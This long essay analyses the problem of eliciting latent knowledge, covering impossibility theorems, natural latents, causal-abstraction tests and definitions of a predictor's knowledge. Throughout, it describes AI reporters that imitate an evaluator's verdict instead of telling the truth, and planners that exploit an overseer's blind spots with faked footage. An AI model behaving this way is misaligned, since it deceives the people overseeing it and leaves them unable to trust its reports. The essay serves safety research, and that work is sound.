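### When every grade is right

Theorem 5.2, the result mentioned at the outset, concerns an evaluator that errs only outside training. Even then, an evaluation simulator is possible if the training strategy does not favor some equally capable agents over others.

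In the paper's example, an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training set. In the proof, an agent might acquire either of two goals from these labels: to give the best available answer about whether the code works, or to match the engineer's verdict. Both goals require the same answers throughout training, so any policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other. Outside training, the agent meets adversarial code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The best answer is then "incorrect" under the first goal and "correct" under the second.

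An agent that understands code perfectly and has the second goal would answer every training question correctly, so it would be as capable on those questions as an honest agent. A training strategy that does not favor one over the other may therefore produce either.

The proof relies on a more general lemma about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin in a game. In training, the coin was at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go there instead of looking for the coin. The developers had specified the right goal, and the agent was good at the game.

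Economists have ways to make honesty the best strategy, but Friedl and colleagues explain why these don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Some scoring rules likewise make forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. These methods work on someone who already wants the object or the score and will receive it. Training instead has to shape what the agent will aim for later, when nobody is rewarding its answers. Applying a scoring rule also requires knowing the true outcome, which nobody knows for a theft that people can't detect.

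Theorem 5.2 needs fewer assumptions than Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 because its proof doesn't use the conditions they inherit from Richens and Everitt's result. Those conditions require, among other things, that the agent makes a single decision and that its answer doesn't change anything that later affects its reward. The vault's reporter would break the second condition if its answer led the owners to cancel a plan and its grade depended on what happened next.

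The proof also works whatever the reason for the evaluator's errors, because it requires only that her verdict be right in training and wrong somewhere else. In the main version of the model, the evaluator understands the world correctly and makes the best use of what she observes, so she can err only because of an informational gap, meaning something she hasn't observed. The code example fits this awkwardly, since the engineer can read every line and still fails to find the fault. Friedl and colleagues treat the fault as a variable she can't observe, although more time might have been enough for her to find it. An evaluator who didn't share the agent's concepts could make the same wrong judgment.

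### How good the overseer would have to be

Theorem 5.2 would not apply to an amplified overseer who never made mistakes, because an agent that imitated her would always give the honest answer. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that enough computation would solve the problem, but the computation would have to provide such an overseer.

The appendix counts the evaluator as mistaken only when the best guess about her verdict differs from the best guess about the truth, with both guesses based on the agent's observations. So imitating her is harmless if she always knows what the agent knows and reasons from it equally well, even if she isn't omniscient. That condition is close to what universality would provide and to the standard in the reduction claim.

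However, she has to meet this standard in every situation that the environment could produce. The theorem applies if she errs in a single strange case, even one that never comes up. In practice, developers could settle for an overseer who is right wherever they intend to use the reporter. This is still demanding in the vault, where the planner searches for footage that people will approve of. If the overseer has a blind spot, a wide enough search may find a plan that exploits it.

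Even an infallible overseer isn't enough if the training cases are too easy. Suppose an amplified team would grade any program correctly, but the training set contains only programs that the lone engineer would also grade correctly. An agent that says what the engineer would say gets full marks. Theorem 5.2 no longer applies, since the team never errs, but the lemma behind it does. The coin game shows the same problem, because its reward would have been correct wherever the coin was. The training set has to include programs that the engineer would get wrong, as well as programs that would expose any other weaker judge whose answers the agent might learn to imitate.

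Giving the overseer more information can lead to the same difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a second set of sensors whose readings the predictor doesn't have to forecast. People see these readings before they label the reporter's training cases, so they catch some tampering they would otherwise miss. But the reporter may learn to predict the extra readings too and answer as a person would after seeing both sets. It would be a better human simulator but would still miss any tampering that neither set of sensors reveals.

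None of this counts against the reduction claim, which is about what an overseer could work out, not what training would produce. If developers had an overseer who could answer every narrow question, they could ask her directly. They need a reporter because asking her about every plan would take too much computation. They hope to get her judgment on a limited number of training cases and have the reporter generalise from those, but the theorem shows that they can't take this generalisation for granted.

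### Is training really indifferent?

Theorem 5.2 applies only if the training strategy is indifferent between equally capable agents. Under the appendix's definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. Even a strategy that always produced honest agents would count as indifferent until the developers had some reason to expect honest agents from it.

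This makes the conclusion rather close to the premise. The proof shows that an honest agent and an evaluation simulator can be equally capable in training, and given the assumption of indifference, it follows that training may produce the simulator. According to the paper's abstract, which makes a stronger claim, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a strategy that grades only behaviour can still favour one agent over another, because gradient descent reaches some networks more easily than others.

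Such a tendency is called an inductive bias. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly allows for it in a similar theorem about testing. If a model can recognise signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests can't identify its aims, since models with different aims may all pass and then behave differently elsewhere. The paper adds that many such models remain possible unless inductive biases or other constraints determine how a model behaves outside the tests.

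Penalties on size and running time are meant to create a useful bias. A training method that examines the agent's internal computation would also fall outside Theorem 5.2. The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible without such a bias or method but, like ARC's counterexamples, gives no probability for it.

Developers can do more if the training set contains even a few cases that separate the two goals. Suppose one program in a thousand has a fault that the lone engineer would miss, and the amplified team labels every program correctly. An agent that imitates the engineer still scores 99.9%, so ordinary training may do little to change it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest shortfall in any situation instead of maximising the average score. The agent's shortfall is 100% on the rare programs, so this training concentrates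 on them. In experiments, agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often, but still did sometimes. The method can't help if every case that separates the goals is missing from training or mislabelled.

Some evidence suggests that good behaviour spreads beyond the cases used in training. OpenAI researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and epistemic humility in a small share of its training conversations. The model then improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, which covered honesty, deception and other behaviours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate*. This suggests that training makes some of the agents that fit its data more likely than others. But someone or something has to score the answers on a benchmark, and an evaluation simulator would do well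 wherever that score matches the evaluator's judgment.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to influence generalisation by telling the model how reliable its evaluator is. In one experiment, a language model judged users' answers to one-digit addition problems. Its reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and measured the evaluator's suggestibility. Each prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a label of 0%, which had never appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied a great deal, and in three of nine runs the model never overcame its initial tendency to agree.

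This result about labels is promising, but the experiment tested an easier problem than eliciting latent knowledge. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it, so the training data contained cases that separated honesty from agreement. The researchers could create those cases because they knew the correct sums. A harder test would be whether a label describing a perfect evaluator could correct a kind of error that no grade in training had exposed.

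Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to build a preference for facts into training. (Ward also co-wrote the impossibility paper.) They would rewrite the training data so that a claim such as "the diamond is safe" normally appears as a record that someone said it. For each such claim, the model must also estimate the probability that it is true and use that estimate to help explain why someone made it. Developers can then ask the model whether the diamond is safe, instead of asking what a person would say about it.

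Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour facts over imitation because one fact can explain many records. Suppose the data include a guard's statement that all was well, an insurance claim and a jeweller's description of an unusual stone. A hidden theft helps explain all three, while the guard's sincere belief explains only the statement. Bengio and colleagues present this expectation as an assumption for experiments to test. The assumption is weakest for a theft that leaves no trace in the data, because the model could then interpret "the diamond is safe" to mean "a careful person would conclude that it is safe" and explain the records just as well.

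They acknowledge that their design only partly solves the elicitation problem, since a model might hold beliefs that it can't express in words. They argue that the design can still be safe, because causing serious harm would require the model to underestimate danger consistently across many questions. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous model by C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss before training favours some models over others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

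Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't measure them. R would be tiny if each underestimate of danger had to arise separately. But a human simulator can make all its errors in a coordinated way because of one misinterpretation, which is taking "what is true" to mean "what people would believe". The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how rare such a model is.

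## Does anything settle which translation is correct?

Interpreting "what is true" as "what people would believe" is a mistake only if something makes the other interpretation correct. The overseer with the unlabelled file needs to know what that something is, because she can search for the correspondence c only if she has a test that c passes and its rivals fail. If several translations pass every test she could run on the predictor's inputs, data and weights, but disagree about the diamond, then more computation won't help her choose among them and the reduction claim is false. If the translations that pass all give the same answers to narrow questions, she doesn't need to choose.

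### Words that could refer to anything

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that a complete record of what people say and do can leave the meaning of their words open. He imagined a linguist among speakers of an untranslated language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever there is one there is the other. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but he would first have to translate "the same", and a translator who prefers rabbit parts can choose a translation of that phrase that fits.

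Hilary Putnam later gave a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. Suppose the predictor's state has three parts. On the intended interpretation, "the diamond" names part 1, "the camera" names part 2, "the thief" names part 3, and "is in the vault" applies to parts 1 and 2. So the diamond is in the vault and the thief isn't. If we swap parts 1 and 3, "the diamond" names part 3, "the thief" names part 1, and "is in the vault" applies to parts 2 and 3. "The diamond is in the vault" is still true and "the thief is in the vault" is still false. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value if the swap covers all the language's names and predicates.

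A natural objection is that "diamond" refers to whatever causes people to see diamonds. Putnam replied that this only adds another sentence, and that a swap can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. His critics answer that causation itself fixes the reference, regardless of any sentences about causation.

Neither example is much of a problem for narrow elicitation. A reporter that used the swapped dictionary consistently would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?" exactly when the diamond was there. Someone who asks whether there is a rabbit on the lawn gets the right answer even from a translator who thinks the word means rabbit parts. The problem would be serious if two translations agreed wherever people can check but disagreed about the diamond elsewhere. Quine held that whole sentences can be indeterminate in roughly this way, so that two complete translation manuals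 could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. He gave no example of this as clear as the rabbit.

### Cheap truth

A similar freedom can defeat training even when developers force the reporter to translate. Suppose they somehow guarantee that the reporter answers by looking up each word in a dictionary, which links the word to some part of the predictor's state, and that it never alters the result. Let Γ be the set of sentences that people have labelled true. Training now searches for what logicians call a model of Γ, an interpretation that makes every sentence in Γ true. Γ usually has many models, so making its sentences true doesn't settle which translation is correct. One model links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. Another might link it to the representation of eggs, if the eggs happened to be in the right places in the training cases.

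Accidental matches like this become more common as the predictor grows, but labels quickly rule them out. The right translation compares one pair of values out of about two trillion in the unlabelled file. If each wrong pair has an even chance of matching each label, about 1,900 wrong pairs would still fit after 30 labels. After 60, the expected number would be about 0.000002.

Adding more labels helps less when two structures really do behave alike. Without its labels, a simple model of the solar system could pass for a model of an atom. But few things in the physical world are exactly alike, so asking enough questions will usually reveal a difference.

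A harder case is a reporter that first predicts what a person would answer, then builds a dictionary that makes the answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model, meaning an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have standard ways of building one. On the night of the faked image, such a reporter would predict that the person will say "safe". It would then find two values in the predictor's state that happen to be equal and interpret their equality as meaning that the diamond is in the room. On the next night it could use a different pair.

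This reporter uses the predictor's state, and its answers are true under its own dictionary, yet it is no more informative than a human simulator. Developers would want it to use the same dictionary every night. A penalty on running time might encourage it to reuse dictionaries, but making it settle on a single one is harder. Even then, a wrong dictionary would fit the labels better than the intended one if people had mislabelled some of the faked images.

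The labels contain no information about how the predictor came to use its variables. The name "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from them. An overseer could look for a similar history in training. She might see a group of values start to respond to diamonds when diamonds first appear in the data, and then follow that group as the network develops. The overseer in the reduction claim has the data and, if she also has the exact procedure, can replay the training as often as she likes. But the connection between those early values and later ones may be lost if the predictor reorganises itself, for example by switching from tracking whole objects to tracking individual cells.

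Sometimes human language lacks a distinction that people would later care about. In 1763, people used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody learned to distinguish for another century. Suppose the vault holds jadeite and some process turns it into nephrite. In the language of 1763, the correct answer to "Is the jade still there?" is "yes", even if people would later discover that they cared only about jadeite. A reporter could consider how people might refine the word and warn them when the answer depends on the refinement. If it adopted a refined meaning without telling them, they would misunderstand the familiar word. This kind of indeterminacy doesn't count against the reduction claim, which covers only questions that are already clear in human terms.

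### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Intervening on the predictor's internals seems to be a much stricter test than comparing answers. Researchers often use a method based on causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, then copy the part of its internal state thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables from the second run into the first. If the network uses that variable, its output should change as the algorithm's would. The share of swaps that give the right output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

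The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. After the swap, they convert the coordinates back and let the network finish its computation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test excludes nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some map aligns them perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one, as all finite texts can. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and must have states that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.

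The proof relies on the states that a swap creates, which usually don't arise from any real input. These artificial states can be numbered in a list, while the states that lead to any given output form a continuous region, which contains far more points than any list. The map can therefore send each artificial state to one that happens to produce the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

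In practice, they could often learn one. Their first task was to decide, given four short vectors, whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. Their most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on small, untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% for random guessing. They then used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task where a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, although those models couldn't do the task.

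Simpler maps better distinguished a model that had learned the naming task from one that hadn't. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, while a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

A less prominent experiment is closer to the overseer's problem because the researchers knew the right answer. Suppose a, b and c are three yes-or-no facts. One algorithm computes "a and b", computes "b and c", and then checks whether either is true. Another computes "a or c" and then checks whether b is also true. The two algorithms always give the same output. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to carry out the first algorithm and another to carry out the second, placing the algorithm's variables in the second layer each time. When they applied linear maps to that layer, the correct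 algorithm scored almost perfectly in both networks, while the rival scored about 75% in one and 65% in the other. With flexible maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same.

The vault has the same structure. Two accounts of the predictor can give identical forecasts of the footage and still differ about an intermediate step, such as where the diamond is. If the overseer accepts any map that passes the intervention test, a larger search will only give her more false accounts to choose from. She needs to restrict which maps she accepts, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. She would also have to decide how much work a map can do and still count as a translator.

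Another check is to train the maps on one set of names and test them on a different set. When the researchers did this, even flexible maps failed on the untrained language model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. The maps had apparently memorised details of particular names in the untrained model, but found something general in the trained one. This is good evidence that the tests can separate real structure from invented structure. But the researchers knew the right answers for the new names, while the vault's owners don't know the right answer when a theft fools the cameras.

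### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell start from a version of Quine's argument in which two models make the same predictions but have very different internal structures. In their example, Alice and Bob agree about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent (hidden) variables.

The theorem uses two conditions. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value is known:

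P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent variable Λ′ is *redundant* if either observation alone is enough to calculate it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias mediates between the rolls, because once we know it, we learn nothing more about one roll from another. If X₁ and X₂ are two small patches of a photograph of a red bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because we can learn it from either patch.

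The main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they never differ. If Λ′ could still take two values, say with probabilities of 90% and 10%, then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) would differ 18% of the time. So Λ′ has only one possible value once we know Λ, which means it is a function of Λ.

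The result also holds approximately. If the mediation condition fails by ε₁ bits and each redundancy condition fails by at most ε₂ bits, then knowing Λ leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′. A bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (the side that came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε₁ is 0. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because the second batch's median might differ if the coin is nearly fair.

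1,000 flips reveal the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The medians are therefore in doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53, which covers 6% of the possibilities. The uncertainty in those cases is about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits (an exact calculation gives 0.058). By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit beforehand. Someone who thinks only in terms of bias can therefore answer questions from someone who thinks only in terms of medians, with very little error.

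So if Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, she is guaranteed to be able to calculate hers from his, even if she has no idea how he thinks. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee because Bob might use either observation as his latent variable, so Alice's must be a function of each. Either observation is a valid mediator, since once we know X₁, for example, X₂ can't tell us anything more about it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's variable mediates too, which excludes trivial cases such as a constant. Alice could always translate a constant, because it is a function of everything, but it would explain nothing.

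For elicitation, the human concept has to satisfy only half of this. It is enough that "diamond" is redundant and that the predictor's state mediates, which it will if it accounts for everything that connects two observations. "Diamond" doesn't have to account for all of that itself.

### The theorem and the rigged camera

Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the footage from two cameras in the vault, and that both show a faked image after a hidden theft. The theorem requires the person and the predictor to agree about the footage, and they nearly do. In the original example, the person gives a 99% probability to seeing the diamond, made up of 98.9% for the diamond being safe and 0.1% for a faked image. The predictor's probability is close to 100%, because it predicts that the cameras will show a fake. The two differ by only about one percentage point on the footage, but they disagree greatly about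 whether the diamond is there.

Redundancy fails because neither camera reveals a hidden theft. Both cameras still determine one variable, whether a diamond appears on screen, and a human simulator already reports that correctly.

The approximate version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor's state contains any information about hidden thefts, which are the cases the owners care about. It limits only the average uncertainty over all nights, and hidden thefts happen on one night in a thousand. On the person's figures, either camera leaves an average of 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about where the diamond is, so the theorem guarantees that the predictor's state leaves at most twice that, or about 0.023 bits. But the total uncertainty about whether there has been a hidden theft is only 0.0114 bits, so a predictor whose state contained no information about hidden thefts would still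 satisfy the guarantee.

The deeper reason for the failure is that the theorem guarantees a translation only where the indirect map c\* is as good as c. When the redundancy condition holds exactly, c\* carries out the translation by generating the first camera's footage from the predictor's state and applying f₁, the person's rule for reading that footage. Christiano and colleagues define the elicitation problem by the opposite case, in which the predictor knows facts that are not visible on camera.

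The theorem is more useful if the observations include things nobody has looked at yet. The person and the predictor might agree about what a jeweller would find if she inspected the pedestal next week, and about what the insurer's scales would show. If each of those would reveal a theft, the diamond's location is redundant over them, and the predictor's state must determine it even though the cameras don't. The theorem doesn't cover a theft that leaves no trace or corrupts every instrument in the same way. It also doesn't apply if the person and the predictor disagree about what the jeweller would find, as they may well do when only the predictor knows about the theft.

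Even a small disagreement of this kind can lead to very different latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of a communication channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in 10¹⁵, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either of them to the other's view. That is far less than the million bits in a message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions almost perfectly.

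The vault example is a small version of this. A person who thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the image is faked has the right hypothesis but gives it almost no weight. The predictor has worked through the actions and gives the same hypothesis nearly all its weight. In the original example, the difference between them came from evidence that favoured the fake by a factor of 48,000, which is only about 16 bits.

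The same post describes a partial repair, which constructs natural latents differently, by redrawing each observation at random given the others. In the channel example, Alice and Bob then largely agree (to within about 100 bits) on what each value of the latent implies for the observations, but they still disagree about which values to expect. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound gets worse as the number of observations grows.

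*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent stays approximately natural however the hypotheses in a mixture are weighted, it is approximately natural under each hypothesis. In the vault, the diamond's location is not robustly natural over the footage, because when the share of hidden thefts is raised from 0.1% to 50%, a diamond on screen leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about whether the real one is there. An overseer could discover this from her own model, without reading the predictor, and would then know not to rely on the cameras to fix the meaning of "diamond".

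### A function that nobody can compute

Even where the theorem applies, "is a function of" means only that one value determines the other. Suppose Bob's variable is Alice's variable encrypted with a key that neither of them has. Each encrypted value has exactly one original, so Bob's variable determines hers. It also mediates, because it contains the same information. But to recover her variable from his, she may have to search through an astronomical number of keys.

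In this example, there is a fact about which translation is correct, and an overseer with unlimited computation could find it. She knows how her variable relates to the observations and can run Bob's model to see which observations go with each of his values. The same argument applies to any predictor and any concept that meet the conditions, so in those cases the theorem supports the reduction claim. It does not support the hope of finding a translator competitively. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who can translate in principle still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

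How wide that range is depends on the world and on how one divides it up. Temperature is natural over large chunks of gas but not over single molecules. Alice and Bob have to agree on a suitable division before the theorem applies. Wentworth and Lorell also have not proved that the concepts people care about most are natural. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* accepts that there could in principle be no faithful mapping between a network's ontology and a person's, but predicts that there is one. It cites interpretability research on trained networks as a reason for optimism, and the case for a faithful mapping has to rest mostly on such evidence.

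### States near a fake

Christiano considered a constraint that applies directly to the faked image. REAL is the human's idea of a situation where the diamond is safe, and FAKE is the idea of one where the diamond is gone and the camera shows a false picture. REAL′ and FAKE′ are the corresponding states of the predictor's model. The correspondence c sends REAL′ to REAL and FAKE′ to FAKE, while the indirect map c\* sends both to REAL.

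It may be hard to tell which map is right from these states alone, but each state has neighbours. TheFAKE′ neighbours are states in which the thief faked the picture slightly differently, including some where the edge of the fake is visible. The REAL′ neighbours include states in which the diamond is a few centimetres to the left. The indirect map sends FAKE′ to "the diamond is safe", but sends a neighbour with a visible edge to "someone has tampered with the camera". A tiny change in the predictor's state therefore completely changes the indirect map's translation. The correspondence c has no such jump, since it sends FAKE′ and its neighbours to various kinds of tampering.

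To make this precise, Christiano considered changes that people can describe in words, such as "suppose the camera turned slightly to the left". Let t be such a change, f(t, s) its effect on a state s of the human's model, and f′(t, s′) its effect on a state s′ of the predictor's. A good translation should satisfy something like

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Making the change and then translating should give the same result as translating and then making the change. De Blanc's method imposed a similar condition on the actions available to an agent, but here the changes can be hypothetical.

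Suppose the camera feed is frozen on an old image. For the left side of the equation for c\*, we turn the camera in the predictor's model. The picture doesn't move, and a person who sees this will conclude that something is wrong with the feed. For the right side, c\* first translates the frozen feed as "the diamond is safe and the camera works". We then turn the camera in the human's model, and the picture moves. The two sides differ, so c\* fails the test. The correspondence c passes because it gives a frozen feed and a missing diamond on both sides.

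Christiano found this appealing but couldn't make it work. The problem is f′. The overseer knows what it means to turn a camera in her own model, but she doesn't know which change to the predictor's millions of values amounts to turning a camera. She would have to learn f′ and c together, and a wrong f′ can hide the mistakes of a wrong c. The easiest f′ to learn takes the predictor's current footage, works out how a person would expect it to look after the camera turned, and finds a state of the predictor's model that produces such footage. With that f′, the picture changes on both sides of the equation, so c\* passes.

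She could try to define "nearby" without using human descriptions, for example by treating two states as close if they differ in only a few values. Christiano thought such assumptions would be very brittle. In the unlabelled file, the diamond is in the room exactly when two particular values are equal, so changing either one turns a state where the diamond is safe into one where it has been stolen. The correct translation would then jump suddenly between two nearby states.

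The predictor can supply f′ for some changes because it takes actions as input. If the vault has a motor that turns the camera, the overseer can add that action to the plan and see how the predictor's state changes. This would expose a frozen image, but not a fake that draws the vault correctly from every angle, because turning the camera would then look the same as if the diamond were safe. To catch that fake, she would need to ask what would happen if it were slightly worse, and no motor in the vault can make that change.

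## How much work may a translator do and still be reporting?

Suppose the predictor's state records where every domino stands in a long row, but nothing in its forecast depends on how they fall. A translator that can do some physics could calculate from the positions that the last domino will knock over a lamp. The answer is correct, but it isn't clear that the predictor knew it. A translator with unlimited computation can derive facts that the predictor never worked out, but one allowed almost no computation will miss facts that the predictor did work out and stores in an awkward form.

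The gap between overseer and predictor therefore depends on what counts as the predictor's knowledge. If the predictor never worked out what happens to the lamp, there is no gap on that question and nothing to elicit.

### Three standards for knowledge

The domino example comes from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. In response to the ELK report, he described three standards for what a predictor knows and numbered them by how hard they would make elicitation.

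Level 3, the hardest, counts everything that correlates with the predictor's state. The translator has to infer everything about the world that can be inferred from a complete record of the predictor's computation. If the record includes the dominoes' positions, for example, the translator has to say how they will fall. Demski sees no danger in a reporter that has more information than the predictor, because overseers worry about missing facts that the predictor has. But inferring everything that correlates with the record seems intractable.

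Level 2 counts whatever a slightly different version of the system could report. Demski imagines owning a book that explains SuperSort, a fictional sorting method better than any real one. If someone asked him to speed up a program that sorts a list, he would look up the method and use it, so in a practical sense he knows how to write SuperSort. If his only copy were encrypted, he would have to try something else. Someone with unlimited computation could get the same information from either copy, but Demski can use only the readable one.

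Level 1 requires the system to know that it knows. Someone might believe that water consists of tiny demons and still make predictions that all agree with chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could answer chemistry questions correctly, so they know that water is H₂O by level 2 but not by level 1. Demski suggests that deceiving people requires knowing that one could have told them the truth, so a method that worked only at level 1 might still prevent deception. Level 1 might also limit how hard the translator is to find, whereas level 2 limits only the work of running it. Demski has no formal definition of level 1, and it may be too narrow for the vault, where a search for good-looking footage can settle on a theft even though no part of the system aims to deceive anyone.

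### A budget for the translator

Demski offers a provisional definition of level 2. Take a program that reads the record of the predictor's computation on a given night. The program either abstains or answers a yes-or-no question, and whenever it answers, it must be right. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer on every night when the program doesn't abstain, provided that

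K + log T < L.

With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds as much to the score as one more bit of program.

The same program has to work every night. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because on any one night either "always say yes" or "always say no" gives the right answer, and both programs are very short. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recommends a similar approach in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 more easily than they can find the prime factors of 1,591, which is puzzling because the two answers have the same content. The puzzle is resolved if knowing an answer means having a method for a whole family of such questions, since someone can have a fast method for multiplying but no fast method for factoring.

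It isn't always clear which family of questions to use. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as an instance of "Is this large number composite?" and easy as a question about numbers that end in 0. Demski's definition has the same weakness. For any fact about any night, there is a program that recognises that night, gives the right answer for it and abstains on all others, so with a large enough L the definition counts every such fact as known.

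The definition can also count too little as knowledge. The vault's predictor gives a 98% probability that the diamond is gone. If that figure is accurate, a program that reports the predictor's best guess will be wrong on about one such night in fifty, so under the strict definition it doesn't show that the predictor knows anything. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would allow some errors but doesn't develop it.

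Counting too little as knowledge is more dangerous than counting too much. Demski distinguishes a vault's AI that uses its hidden knowledge to carry out a harmful plan from one that ignores a burglar because the burglary doesn't affect its reward. He considers the harmful plan more worrying and conjectures, without proof, that whenever a system's plans depend on a fact, some fairly short and fast program could extract that fact. If he is right, a reporter that revealed everything such programs could extract would expose harmful plans.

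### The encrypted book passes the test

The score has a more serious problem, which some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the record contains an encrypted book, and we compare three programs on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Program | Length K (bits) | Steps T | K + log T | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every key to the book | 2,000 | 2¹²⁸ | 2,128 | About 10 trillion years |
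| Has the key written into it | 2,128 | 2³⁰ | 2,158 | About a nanosecond |
| Translates a complicated predictor | 10,000 | 2⁴⁰ | 10,040 | About a microsecond |

If L is 5,000, the predictor counts as knowing what the encrypted book says but not the facts that the translator would report. Demski wanted the opposite result from the example.

The score, K + log T, is the logarithm of roughly how many steps it takes to find a program by random guessing. A random string of bits matches a given K-bit program with probability 1 in 2ᴷ, so guessing programs and running each for T steps takes about 2ᴷ × T steps on average. But developers find programs by training, not by blind guessing. Training produces networks with billions of parameters, so a long program can take fairly little computation to find, but it has to be run again for every question.

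One repair is to limit K and T separately, for example to 20,000 bits and 2⁵⁰ steps. With these limits, the translator passes and the program that tries every key fails. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, also set a separate time limit when measuring how much an observer can learn from data. Among programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the bits needed to describe the data with its help. They call this program's length "epiplexity", and it represents the structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits look random to that observer.

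Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. Levin complexity, which adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, as Demski does, rates the output as simple because a short, fast program produces it from the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of such a generator has almost no learnable structure and looks almost entirely random.

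But separate limits on K and T don't exclude a program with the key written into it, which is both short and fast. They exclude the encrypted book only if the key changes from night to night, so that no single program can contain it. Finzi and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the seed at random. If one key opens every book, that program exists even though nobody has found it. Limits on K and T restrict the work of running a translator, so excluding this program would also require limiting the work of finding it. What the predictor knows would then depend partly on how people search.

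The encrypted book is consistent with the reduction claim, because trying every key takes only a finite amount of computation. It still matters for competitive elicitation, because a reporter that had to reveal the book's contents would need far more computation than the predictor.

### What the predictor uses

Christiano and colleagues at ARC list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. The question must be unambiguous, the two answers must differ substantially, and the fact must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words. Most importantly, some feature of the model's computation must reliably correlate with the fact, and this correlation must cause the model's lower loss. In the case at hand, the model must also do better than it would have done if the fact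 had been otherwise.

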